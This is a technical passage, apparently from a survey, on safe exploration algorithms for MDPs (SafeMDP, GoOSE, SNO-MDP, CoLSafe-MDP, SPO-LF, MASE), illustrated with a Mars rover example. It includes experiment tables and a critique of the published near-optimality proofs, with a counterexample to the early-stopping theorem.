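The baseline without expanders is the most informative comparison because it had the same safety rules and number of measurements as the full method. Its poor result shows how much depends on choosing measurements that can enlarge the certified set. The baseline without a return requirement shows that a rover can meet the safety threshold at every step and still explore poorly.

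However, these results all come from one piece of terrain and one starting point. Three of the baselines are essentially SafeMDP with a component removed, so the experiment tests whether the components are useful, not whether SafeMDP is better than other published methods. Two reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper objected that it took its setting from Moldovan and Abbeel but did not compare its results with theirs. Another asked how exploration connects to the usual reinforcement learning goal of maximising long-term return. SafeMDP does not address that goal, because it treats every part of the safe set as equally worth knowing.

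### Learning only what the goal requires

Suppose another hundred cells extend to the left of cell 0, and the rover only needs to reach cell 4 on the right. SafeMDP would explore in both directions. It would keep exploring even after certifying the way to cell 4, as long as expanders with wide intervals remained on the left.

In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues objected that their own earlier method, and similar ones for safe Bayesian optimization, reduce uncertainty along the whole boundary of the safe set, most of which may be irrelevant to the task. The waste grows with the number of dimensions. A one-dimensional corridor has at most two ends, but the edge of a safe area on a two-dimensional map can run past hundreds of cells.

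The alternative, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on for any planner that would be unsafe on its own. The planner, called an oracle, proposes a target anywhere in the optimistic safe set X⁺. If the target is also in X⁻, the agent may go there immediately. Otherwise, the agent takes safety measurements until the target either joins X⁻, so the agent may visit it, or drops out of X⁺, so the planner must propose another.

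To choose its measurements, the agent gives each uncertified state in X⁺ a priority, for example according to how short the route from there to the target would be if all of X⁺ were safe. It then looks for the highest-priority state that it might be able to certify directly from X⁻. Among the states in X⁻ that could certify it, the agent measures the one with the widest interval, ignoring any whose interval is already no wider than ε. In the extended corridor with cell 4 as the target, the rover therefore works its way right and takes no measurements on the left. If all states have the same priority, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does.

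GoOSE also expands X⁻ repeatedly within each round until it stops growing. If the lower bounds already let the agent certify a chain of m states one after another, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to add them all, while GoOSE needs one. This removes the delay that could make SafeMDP stop too early on a fine map.

In the blocked corridor, where g(2) is 0.9 and cell 3 is unsafe, the rover again drives right towards cell 4. If ε = 0.1, cell 3 drops out of X⁺ after two measurements in cell 2, because GoOSE deducts ε from the upper bounds. Without the deduction, this would take five measurements. Cell 4 drops out at the same time because it can only be reached through cell 3, so the planner must choose a different target.

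Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever priorities the designer chooses. The proof of the time limit relies on the agent never measuring a state again once its interval is narrower than ε. This limits the number of measurements at each state, and hence the total, regardless of their order. The bound has the same form as SafeMDP's. In the worst case, such as when the planner keeps proposing targets that turn out to be unreachable, GoOSE therefore needs as many measurements as a method that explores everything.

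As a corollary, if the planner's proposals depend only on its observations, the targets that the agent actually visits are the same as if the planner had started with a fixed safe set S, where R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ S ⊆ R̄_0(S₀). A planner that would find the best reward on S without any safety constraint will therefore also find it with GoOSE, after at most the extra safety measurements that the bound allows. SafeMDP lacked this link between learning about safety and earning a reward.

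### GoOSE in simulated worlds and on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP at finding a safe path from a start to a goal. They generated 800 artificial worlds, 100 for each of eight map sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 cells. On average, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find the first path.

They then used terrain from 16 locations on Mars, with maps of 100 to 150 cells on each side and cells ten metres wide. Four pairs of start and goal on each map gave 64 scenarios. The table shows the geometric means as percentages of SafeMDP's results:

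| | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route driven while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed 70% fewer measurements than SafeMDP. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this larger gain than in the artificial worlds to the larger maps. They had tested SafeMDP on only one terrain, so this evidence is much broader. However, the comparison favours GoOSE because SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account.

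SafeExpOpt-MDP is the more serious competitor. Its rover took 28% more measurements than GoOSE's, and solving two MDPs at every step made its computation almost 14 times slower. But its exploration route had only about one eighteenth of the cost. On Mars, where driving takes far longer than computing, this could easily make it the better choice, although SafeExpOpt-MDP, unlike GoOSE, may never find a path even when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues point out that the designer can reduce the cost of GoOSE's route by giving a lower priority to states far from the agent. Their theorem would still apply, since it holds for any priorities.

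In the MDP experiments, the goal was fixed in advance, so no planner was needed to propose targets. These experiments show how efficiently GoOSE determines whether a given state is safe to visit, but not how well it works when the agent is still learning where the reward is. Turchetta and colleagues tested that case only in safe Bayesian optimization, with GP-UCB as the planner, and GoOSE approached the best safely reachable value faster than SafeOpt did.

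Hübotter and colleagues extend directed exploration in the same setting. GoOSE's agent measures the most uncertain of the states that could certify its target, which is not always the most informative one. Their method instead picks the measurement that most reduces uncertainty at the targets, which are all the settings that might be safe and might be better than the best certified one. The optimizer therefore learns about reward and safety together. In two synthetic tests and in tuning a simulated quadcopter's controller, the method did at least as well as SafeOpt and the other safe methods they compared. A rover using such a rule would also have to account for the driving each measurement requires.

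## Earning reward inside the certified region: SNO-MDP and its successors

SafeMDP identifies which states are safe but does not optimize reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP pursues reward from the start and may never explore enough to find the highest reward. Wachi and Sui designed SNO-MDP (safe near-optimal MDP) to learn which states are safe first and then optimize reward within them, an approach they adapted from safe Bayesian optimization.

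In the first phase, the agent explores as in SafeMDP until no expander's interval is wider than ε. It also measures the reward along the way, so it begins the second phase with some idea of where the reward is. Wachi and Sui have their rover take the shortest route to each expander, but they point out that it could learn more by preferring routes through uncertain cells.

In the second phase, the agent leaves X⁻ as it is and solves the Bellman equation

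J(s) = max over actions a with f(s, a) in X⁻ of { U(s′) + γ J(s′) }, where s′ = f(s, a)

Here U(s′) is the upper end of the confidence interval for the reward at s′. The agent takes the best action, measures the reward at the state it reaches, updates U and solves the equation again. Its estimates stay fixed during each round of planning, so value iteration is enough to solve the equation.

### Planning with a fixed set

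SNO-MDP replaces the unknown set in the Bellman equation for V* with X⁻, which the agent knows. The rover in the corridor started with five possible equations and has only one after the first phase. Measurements in the second phase cannot change which actions the rover may take, so it no longer needs to estimate their value for learning about safety. SafeExpOpt-MDP had to approximate that value with the weight η.

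When cell 0 had a reward of 0.6, every choice of η failed in one of the two corridors. SNO-MDP succeeds in both. In the open corridor, the rover certifies all five cells and then settles in cell 4. In the blocked corridor, it certifies cells 0 to 2 in the first phase, then drives back to cell 0 to collect 0.6 per step. The drawback is the time spent exploring, which gains the rover nothing in the blocked corridor.

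The second phase is optimistic about the reward because the agent may not have visited the best certified state. In the usual corridor, where cells 0 to 3 have a reward of 0.1, SafeMDP's five measurements certified cell 4 without a visit. A GP with a length scale of 2 then predicts a reward of 0.09 in cell 4, with a standard deviation of 0.31. A rover that maximized the predicted mean would stay in a cell with a reward of 0.1 and never find the reward of 1 in cell 4. With a multiplier of 2, the upper bound is 0.71 in cell 4 and at most about 0.3 elsewhere, so the rover drives to cell 4.

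If the reward in cell 4 had been only 0.1, measuring it would have lowered the upper bound to about 0.3, and the rover would have lost a few steps at most. An optimistic estimate of the reward thus leads the agent to take the measurement that corrects it. An optimistic estimate of safety also leads the agent to a corrective measurement, but taking it may destroy the agent. SNO-MDP therefore uses upper bounds on g only to decide where to explore, and lower bounds to decide where the agent may go.

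### Stopping exploration early

In the corridor with a hundred extra cells on the left, the first phase explores them all, even after the rover has found a cell whose reward no other cell is likely to match. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety). In each round, the agent solves an auxiliary MDP whose states are the optimistic safe set X⁺. Each certified state gets the lowest plausible reward, the lower end of its reward interval, and every other state in X⁺ gets the highest. These rewards make leaving the certified region look as attractive as the data allow. If the optimal policy for this MDP never leads from a certified state to an uncertified one, the agent stops exploring.

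Suppose the rover has certified cells 0 to 2, and γ = 0.9. Cells 3 and 4 are uncertified and have a highest plausible reward of 1. The lowest plausible reward is 0 in cells 1 and 2, and x in cell 0. From cell 2, the rover can enter cell 3 and stay there, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, or return to cell 0 and stay there, which is worth 0.9 × 10x = 9x. It therefore stops exploring only if x is at least 1.11.

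This test is strict because it also applies to certified states at the edge, one step from the unknown. If x were 0.81, a rover in cell 0 would prefer to stay there, since reaching cell 3 would take two steps without reward. But exploration stops only if the reward the rover is sure of exceeds the highest reward it considers possible in the neighboring uncertified cell by enough to make up for the drive back from the edge.

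Once the test succeeds, the agent plans only within the set Y of states that the auxiliary policy leads to from certified states. (Taken literally, Wachi and Sui's formula includes only states that follow from every certified state, but they presumably mean at least one.) With x = 1.2, the policy keeps the agent in cell 0 and moves it from cell 1 to cell 0 and from cell 2 to cell 1. Y is then {0, 1}, so in the second phase the agent plans within a smaller set than X⁻.

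### Weighting states by their probability of being safe

ES² treats all of X⁺ as if it were going to turn out safe, however unlikely that is. P-ES², the practical variant, instead uses the GP's probability that a state is safe:

p(s) = Φ( (μ(s) − h)/σ(s) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the safety estimate, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Wachi and Sui add a virtual state z to the auxiliary MDP, with no reward and no way out. A move to s′ succeeds with probability p(s′) and otherwise ends in z. The Bellman equation becomes

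V(s) = max over a of { p(s′) · ( r′(s′) + γ V(s′) ) }

where r′ is the reward from ES², low in certified states and high in the others. The agent again stops exploring if the optimal policy keeps it among certified states.

In the blocked corridor, cell 3 had an 88% chance of being safe under the GP after three measurements. If the cell's highest plausible reward is 1, entering it and staying there is now worth 0.88/(1 − 0.9 × 0.88) = 4.23 instead of 10. The rover in the previous example would stop exploring once x reached 0.47.

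The probability explains only a small part of this change. An 88% chance of a value of 10 is worth 8.8, which would put the limit at 0.98. The rest arises because the virtual MDP's equation applies the risk again at every step the rover spends in cell 3, even though one visit would show whether the cell is safe. The effect grows with the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a permanent reward of 1 behind a 90% chance of safety has an expected value of 90, but the equation gives 8.3. P-ES² therefore has a strong bias towards stopping. It may settle for a reward half as large as one that lies a single safe cell further on, and Wachi and Sui accordingly claim no guarantee of near-optimality for it.

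Neither test affects the agent's safety. They determine only when the agent stops expanding X⁻, and it stays inside X⁻ either way.

### Wachi and Sui's experiments

The first experiment used GP-Safety-Gym, a simulated environment that Wachi and Sui built and made public. It shows safety as height and reward as colour. The agent explored a 20 by 20 grid with random reward and safety functions, and could measure the values of both functions in its own cell and the neighbouring ones. The discount factor was 0.99. Wachi and Sui compared SNO-MDP with SafeMDP, SafeExpOpt-MDP and an agent that knew both functions from the start.

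After switching to its second phase, SNO-MDP earned as much reward per step as an agent given the reward and safety functions in advance, and more than SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP. P-ES² reached a high reward sooner than ES², and none of the methods took an unsafe action.

The second experiment used a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, with a random but smooth reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and a slope limit of 25°. The table shows the reward that each method accumulated over the whole episode, as a share of what the fully informed agent earned:

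| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, the method it was meant to improve on. The scores reflect the reward a rover misses while exploring, and full exploration takes up much of the episode. If a rover earns at SafeMDP's rate of 0.34 while exploring and at the full rate of 1 afterwards, it spent roughly 77% of the episode exploring without early stopping, 33% with ES² and 29% with P-ES². A longer episode would narrow these differences, because exploration happens only once.

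Most of the gain therefore comes from stopping early. Switching to P-ES², which gives up the guarantee, adds only another 0.03, and this could be chance because the comparison uses a single piece of terrain.

The scores also depend on how the reward is spread. In 2018, Wachi and colleagues tested SafeExpOpt-MDP on the same stretch of Mars, but with reward only inside one rectangular region of scientific interest. SafeMDP collected 8% of the reward that the fully informed agent did, compared with 34% when the reward was smooth. SafeExpOpt-MDP collected 57%, almost the same share as in 2020. A rover that ignores the reward still comes across some of it when the reward is spread everywhere, so a smooth reward raises the scores of methods that explore for a long time. Wachi and Sui did not test SNO-MDP with a concentrated reward.

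Finding the reward can also be harder than finding out which states are safe. On the larger map near Holden Crater, which had 70 by 70 cells of 25 metres, SafeExpOpt-MDP collected 67 units of reward. An agent that knew from the start which states were safe collected 78, so certifying more terrain faster would have helped very little there. An agent that also knew the reward collected 458.

### CoLSafe-MDP

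A GP is slow to update because the standard calculation inverts a matrix with one row and one column per measurement. Ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, keeps SNO-MDP's two phases but replaces the GPs.

Their replacement, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, is a local weighted average. To estimate g at a state s, the agent averages its measurements near s:

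ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, s_τ) y_τ / κ(s), where κ(s) = Σ K(s, s_τ)

Both sums run over all measurements so far. The kernel K gives each measurement a weight between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the measurement is further away than a bandwidth λ. Murali and colleagues used a box kernel, which weights all measurements within the bandwidth equally. The agent estimates the reward the same way.

On a finite map, the agent can store the two sums for every cell. When a new measurement arrives, the agent updates only the cells within the bandwidth, adding one term to their sums. If neighbouring cells are 1 apart and λ = 1, each update changes five cells, however many measurements the agent has already taken.

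The confidence interval extends to either side of the estimate by

Lλ + (σ/κ) · √(1 + ν) · √( 2 ln( (2|S|/δ) √(1 + ν) ) )

where σ bounds the noise, |S| is the number of states and ν is the sum of the squared weights. The second part comes from the noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The first part, Lλ, is there because the agent averages over cells up to λ away, whose true values may differ from g(s) by as much as Lλ. With the settings of Murali and colleagues' grid test (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 cells), the numbers are:

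| Measurements within the bandwidth | Part due to noise | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.080 |

The interval always extends at least 0.08 on either side. A smaller bandwidth would lower this floor. With λ = 0.01, the floor would be 0.0008, but each cell would use only its own measurements, so the rover would have to collect enough of them in every cell. Cells with no measurement within the bandwidth have an interval of infinite width, and the rover can certify them only through the Lipschitz condition.

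Unlike SNO-MDP's first phase, this one continues until every certified state, expander or not, has an interval no wider than a chosen limit 2β̄. When there are no expanders, the agent measures the most uncertain certified state. This takes longer, but it also removes most of the uncertainty about the reward, because the reward and safety intervals have the same width at every state. The second phase therefore starts with a reasonably accurate estimate of the reward and uses the reward's upper bounds as SNO-MDP does.

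In the worst case, the first phase takes D·|S|·N moves, where D is the greatest distance the rover may have to drive between two certified states and N is the number of measurements needed to bring a half-width down to β̄. For β̄ = 0.1, N is 97. On a fully certified 20 by 20 grid, where D is 38, the bound is about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells.

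### CoLSafe-MDP against SNO-MDP

Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, with the ES² variant of SNO-MDP. On a synthetic 20 by 20 grid, the two methods' best rewards were similar. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations, but its computing time stayed nearly flat as the number of iterations rose from 50 to 300, while the GP's rose steeply.

They then used Martian terrain from a cratered area at about 31° south, where one sixth of the cells were unsafe, and generated the rewards at random:

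| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward, exploration | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward, second phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |

CoLSafe-MDP also had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one during exploration.

The reported count of 1,979 certified states cannot be right for the grid that Murali and colleagues describe. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and if one sixth of them are unsafe, at most about 1,333 can be certified correctly. A count of 1,979 would need a grid of at least 2,375 cells. Either the grid was larger than described or the count includes something other than distinct cells, so their statement that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states is unreliable.

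Even with a correct count, this would be an odd measure of success, because ES² is meant to stop the agent from certifying states it does not need, whereas CoLSafe-MDP explores everything it can. The gap in reward is more informative. If ES² had worked as intended, SNO-MDP's smaller region would have contained a policy about as good as the best one, yet SNO-MDP's mean reward hardly rose after exploration. The settings may be one reason. Murali and colleagues report that they had to choose different hyperparameters from Wachi and Sui's to reproduce SNO-MDP's results, including a safety length scale of 1 instead of 2 in the synthetic test, and they carried their settings over to the Mars test. Because the experiment changes the estimator, the stopping rule and the baseline's settings together, we cannot tell how much of the difference in reward is due to the estimator.

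The saving in computing time is easier to attribute to the estimator, and is almost fourteenfold during exploration but only 2.4-fold over both phases. For a rover, it has to be weighed against the extra driving. Ten seconds of computing on a desktop machine is less than a rover needs for a single move, though onboard processors are much slower and the GP's disadvantage grows with every measurement. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less sample-efficient, but their plot of the reward in the synthetic test uses a normalised number of steps, so it does not show how many more moves CoLSafe-MDP needed.

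### Learning reward and safety from the same features

SNO-MDP learns about the ground only by driving over it or next to it, while a real rover has cameras. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, let the agent see a feature vector φ(s) for every state within its sensor range. The features might describe how steep and how sandy the ground looks. The agent does not know at first what they imply. The model assumes

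r(s) = m_r( φ(s) · θ_r ) and g(s) = m_g( φ(s) · θ_g )

where θ_r and θ_g are unknown weights and m_r and m_g are known increasing functions. This is a generalized linear model. The agent measures r and g where it stands, estimates the weights and applies them to everything in view.

This removes the need for a Lipschitz constant. In the corridor where g(2) is 0.9 and g(3) is 1.6, a rover with only the Lipschitz bound stops at cell 2 although cell 3 is safe. A rover that can see cell 3 and has learned the weights accurately enough can certify cell 3 from its features, even if g jumps from one cell to the next. Unfamiliar ground now limits the rover. A rover that has driven only on bare rock cannot judge a patch of sand one cell away, but once it has measured some sand, it can judge all the sand it sees.

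The agent's uncertainty about both the reward and the safety of a state depends on how much the state's features differ from those it has already measured, so a move that reduces one uncertainty also reduces the other. The algorithm, SPO-LF, therefore drops the separate exploration phase. From the start, the agent plans over X⁺ with optimistic rewards but enters only certified states.

On its own, this rule often left the agent stuck in a place with little reward. In the open corridor, suppose the rover is in cell 2 and cell 3 is not yet certified. The optimistic plan, worth 9.1, is to drive on to cell 4. Because the rover may not enter cell 3, it can either stay for one step, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.29, or turn back, which is worth 7.56. It stays, planning to drive on at the next step, but then it faces the same choice. Measuring the same features again teaches it little about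 a cell that looks different.

Wachi and colleagues solve this by adding a rule for when the best next state is uncertified. The agent then ignores reward and plans the most informative route it can through certified states. After reaching the most uncertain of those states, it resumes pursuing reward.

The experiments tested SPO-LF on a 25 by 25 grid with five random features per cell. The agent could see the features in a 7 by 7 area in front of it. The most useful comparison is with an agent that used the same linear model but explored first and sought reward later, as SNO-MDP does. Both reached a near-optimal policy, but SPO-LF did so sooner. Neither took an unsafe action, while an agent that ignored safety averaged 3.4 unsafe actions. A version of SNO-MDP with a GP over locations did not reach a near-optimal policy, but the test put it at a disadvantage because neighbouring cells need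 not be alike when features are random. The GP methods also became too slow on large maps, such as one of 150 by 150 cells, which SPO-LF could handle.

SPO-LF needs more than a safe seed to start, because its confidence intervals are valid only after the agent has seen sufficiently varied features. Wachi and colleagues gave it ten safety measurements in advance. In a second test, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, they gave SPO-LF and three deep-learning baselines forty each. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF learned about as quickly as the baselines and took no unsafe actions, while all three baselines took some during training. Wachi and colleagues had divided the map into 50 by 50 cells, and they describe SPO-LF as still far from practical for continuous problems.

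### Safety thresholds that change

SNO-MDP certifies its region for one safety threshold h and then keeps that region. If the threshold rises later, for example because the rover's wheels have worn down, the region may contain states that no longer meet it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 100 random worlds on the usual 20 by 20 grid. With a constant threshold, SNO-MDP and the paper's own algorithm, MASE, earned the same reward without violations. When the threshold varied over time, SNO-MDP violated it in 87 cases, while MASE never violated it and earned 2.4 times as much reward.

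MASE checks at every step which actions are certainly safe under the current threshold. If there are none, it uses an emergency stop, which returns the agent to its starting state. It also penalises the action that led to the dead end, so that the agent learns to avoid such situations. The penalty is inversely proportional to the remaining uncertainty about safety, so a stop made only because the agent knew too little is penalised less than one where the danger was clear. The agent does not need to know the transitions in advance or certify a way back, and it can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the reward.

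The emergency stop replaces the returnability condition, and the agent relies on it heavily. In one simulated driving task, it ended 397 of 500 training episodes, including 46 of the last 100. Wachi and colleagues note that such stops may require human intervention and can be too expensive in hazardous places. A Mars rover has nobody to return it to its starting point, so it would still have to certify a safe path back.

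## What the near-optimality guarantee says and whether its proof holds

In its second phase, SNO-MDP plans with optimistic reward estimates inside the certified set. Wachi and Sui's second theorem compares such a plan with the benchmark V*. With high probability, and for all but t* time steps,

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − V_max · ( Δ + Σ/R_max )

Here s is the agent's current state, π is the policy it has just computed, and t* is the upper bound on the number of moves for exploring safety, which was 14 million in the earlier example with 500 states.

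### The terms of the bound

V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the highest total discounted reward any policy could get. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it is 100.

Δ is the probability that some confidence interval for the safety function is wrong. The theorem's bound allows for the agent losing the full V_max with this probability.

Σ stands for the agent's remaining uncertainty about the reward:

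Σ = ½ √( CαΓ/t* )

C is the same constant as in SafeMDP's bound, but with the noise of the reward measurements, Γ is the maximum information gain for the reward, and α is the square of the multiplier in the reward's confidence intervals. (Wachi and Sui set α to the multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan and then use its square root in the intervals. A multiplier of 5.2 thus becomes 2.3, and the theorem they cite does not cover intervals that narrow. Defining α as the square fixes this.)

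With Δ = 0.05 and Σ = 0.1, the gap is 100 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 15. More data can reduce the 10 that comes from Σ, but not the 5 that comes from Δ. The designer can reduce Δ's contribution by choosing a smaller Δ beforehand. For example, Δ = 0.001 reduces it from 5 to 0.1.

In the five-cell corridor, where γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10, the same Δ and Σ give a gap of 1.5. At ε = 0.1, V*(0) is 7.561, so the theorem guarantees a policy with value at least 6.06. At ε = 0.3, V*(0) is 1.0 and the guaranteed value is −0.5, which every policy exceeds because all rewards are positive.

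V* can be far below V_safe, the value of the best truly safe policy, so the theorem does not guarantee a value close to V_safe. It also guarantees nothing about the reward during the first t* steps, so a mission shorter than t* could end before the guarantee applies.

### The proof

The proof starts from the fact that, after complete exploration, X⁻ contains R̄_ε(S₀), so the agent could follow the benchmark policy.

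The next step uses optimism. If the reward's confidence intervals are correct, the upper bound U(s) is at least r(s) in every state, so the benchmark policy has value at least V* under U. The agent picks the policy with the highest value J under U, so J is also at least V*.

It remains to show that the optimism is not too great. If the agent's policy leads along the path x₁, x₂, x₃, …, then

J(s) − V^π(s) = ( U(x₁) − r(x₁) ) + γ ( U(x₂) − r(x₂) ) + γ² ( U(x₃) − r(x₃) ) + …

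If U exceeds r by at most w in every state on the path, the sum is at most w/(1 − γ). The policy's true value is then at least J − w/(1 − γ), and so at least V* − w/(1 − γ).

This argument is sound, but Wachi and Sui's version needs two corrections. They take U − r to be at most half the width of the confidence interval, but the true reward can lie at the lower end of the interval, so the difference can be as large as the full width. The theorem should therefore contain 2Σ instead of Σ. Chowdhury and Gopalan and Murali and colleagues include this factor of 2 in their analyses.

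The other correction improves the guarantee by removing the term Δ. In the proof, Δ bounds the probability that the agent leaves X⁻. But the agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic, and plans only with actions that stay in X⁻, so it never leaves X⁻ once the set has stopped growing. A wrong safety interval could add an unsafe state to X⁻ but could not take the agent out of it, and the words "with high probability" already cover the case of a wrong interval. In the example, the two corrections together change the gap from 15 to 20.

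### Uncertainty in places the agent has not measured

The serious problem is the claim that the reward uncertainty is small. Wachi and Sui state as a lemma that at time t* the half-width of the reward interval is at most Σ. They put no restriction on the state, and they cite a lemma by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

σ₀(x₁) + σ₁(x₂) + … + σ_{T−1}(x_T) ≤ √( 4(T + 2)Γ_T )

Each term is the standard deviation at the point the algorithm is about to measure. Dividing by T shows that the average uncertainty at the measured points goes to zero. The inequality contains no information about any other point.

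Suppose a rover starts at the right end of a certified strip of 20 cells, and only the cell where it stands is an expander. In the first phase, it measures that cell repeatedly. The average in the lemma shrinks, but with a length scale of 2, the standard deviation of the reward at the left end stays at practically 1. With a multiplier of 2, the reward interval there is 4 wide, however long the rover continues.

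The corresponding step works for safety because Turchetta and colleagues' agent always measures the expander with the widest safety interval. SNO-MDP uses the same rule in its first phase, so its agent chooses where to go by the safety intervals and learns about the reward only in the states it visits. Even the safety intervals may stay wide in certified states that are not expanders.

This is hard to see from the formula for Σ because the formula contains t*. In the example with 14 million moves, Σ is 0.0018 if CαΓ has the same value for the reward as for safety. Σ is calculated as if every move spent on safety had also reduced the largest remaining uncertainty about the reward.

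The failure of the lemma does not by itself make the theorem false, because the second phase might make up for it. The actual first phase is usually much shorter than t*, which leaves the agent time to learn about the reward, and optimistic planning leads it to states with wide confidence intervals. The agent also needs narrow intervals only along the path it plans to take.

The theorem is also false as written, for a reason that Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill found in other optimistic algorithms (*Unifying PAC and Regret*, 2017). If the confidence intervals contain a factor that grows with the total running time, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In SNO-MDP, the multiplier grows without limit because Γ does. The upper bound at a cell that the rover has stopped visiting therefore rises until the rover plans to go there again.

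For example, take two certified cells with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and let γ = 0.9. From the better cell, V* is 9, but a plan to move to the other cell and stay there has a value of 1. The rover makes such a plan infinitely often, and each time the plan's value is 8 below the benchmark. If the theorem's gap is less than 8, no finite t* can cover all these steps. In practice the effect is small, since the multiplier grows only logarithmically, and Wachi and Sui kept it constant in their experiments.

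### Counting the reward measurements separately

The simplest repair is to insert a phase for learning the reward. Once X⁻ is complete, the agent repeatedly drives to the certified state with the widest reward interval and measures the reward there. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so that the upper bounds can never rise. SafeMDP's argument now applies to the reward. After T measurements, every certified state has a reward interval of width w with

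w² ≤ CαΓ/T

The agent needs at most CαΓ/ω² measurements to bring all widths down to ω. After that, every plan's value is within ω/(1 − γ) of V*.

With C = 1.73, αΓ = 100, γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.1, this takes about 17,000 measurements and guarantees a gap of at most 10. If X⁻ has 500 states, each trip takes at most 499 moves, so the phase takes at most about 9 million moves, which is small compared with the 173 million in the corrected bound for exploring safety. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require a hundred times as many measurements.

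*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, the bandit algorithm that inspired SNO-MDP. StageOpt already kept the two counts separate. It spends T₀ steps expanding the safe set to accuracy ε and T₁ steps optimizing the reward to accuracy ζ. The reward analysis is easier in the bandit setting because StageOpt measures the option with the highest upper bound, so Chowdhury and Gopalan's lemma is enough. A rover's plan, by contrast, depends on the rewards along a whole path, which the rover measures only as it drives.

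An agent can also learn the reward without a separate phase if it follows each plan for H steps before making a new one. Suppose it caps U at R_max. If all the reward intervals at the first H states of a plan are at most ω wide, the plan is within

ω/(1 − γ) + γ^H · V_max

of V*. If a plan is worse than that, at least one of its first H states has a wider interval, and the agent is about to measure that state. Suppose further that n measurements at a state are always enough to bring its interval down to ω. Each state can then be responsible for at most n bad plans, so there are at most n·|X⁻| bad plans in total. The agent measures only the states that its plans pass through, and ignores certified states that look poor even under optimistic assumptions.

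### A two-state test of early stopping

ES², the early-stopping test, ends the first phase once a cautious agent would no longer want to leave the certified states. Wachi and Sui's third theorem states that SNO-MDP with ES² has the same guarantee as before, with t* replaced by the time at which the test first succeeds. The following example, which readers can check by hand, shows that the theorem is wrong.

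A rover has certified two states, C and D. In each it can stay or switch to the other, γ is 0.9, and no other state remains in X⁺. Its reward intervals are correct:

| State | Lower bound | True reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

1. In the auxiliary MDP of ES², certified states get their lower bounds as rewards. Staying in C is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and staying in D is worth 1. From D, switching to C is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.
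2. The best policy therefore leads to C from both states. C is certified, so the test succeeds, and the rover will from now on plan only within Y = {C}.
3. In the second phase the rover stays in C. By its optimistic estimate this is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and in truth it is worth 5.5.
4. The best policy from C is to switch to D and stay there, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

The proof relies on the paper's claim (Lemma 8) that the optimistic value is at least V* in every certified state. The claim fails here, because the optimistic value is 6 and V* is 9. The loss of 3.5 is permanent, because the rover never enters D again and so never observes D's reward of 0.9.

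The proof of the lemma wrongly replaces a maximum over X⁺ with a maximum over Y. For state C, the first maximum is 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 and the second is 0.55 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.65. The replacement would be valid if the benchmark policy also moved into Y. But Y contains the states that look best when the rover assumes the lowest plausible rewards, and D looks bad under that assumption only because the rover knows so little about it.

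The loss can exceed what the theorem allows. Suppose the rover could not rule out a third, very rewarding-looking state for a long time, and measured C thousands of times while trying to certify that state. The test succeeded only when the state dropped out of X⁺. Σ is then small because its formula gives all measurements equal weight. With Δ and Σ both at 0.05, the theorem allows a loss of at most 1, or 1.5 with the missing factor of 2.

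Letting the rover plan with all of X⁻ in the second phase solves this example but is not enough in general. It works here because D's upper bound of 1.0 leads the rover to go there and stay. But suppose that the certified route from C to D takes 20 moves and yields almost no reward, while a one-way shortcut through an uncertified state E takes two. E belongs to R̄_ε(S₀) and has a reward of 0.1, though the rover knows only that it is at most 0.2. The test still succeeds, since D looks poor from C. The rover's best optimistic plan within X⁻ is again to stay in C, for a value of 6, but the benchmark takes the shortcut and earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

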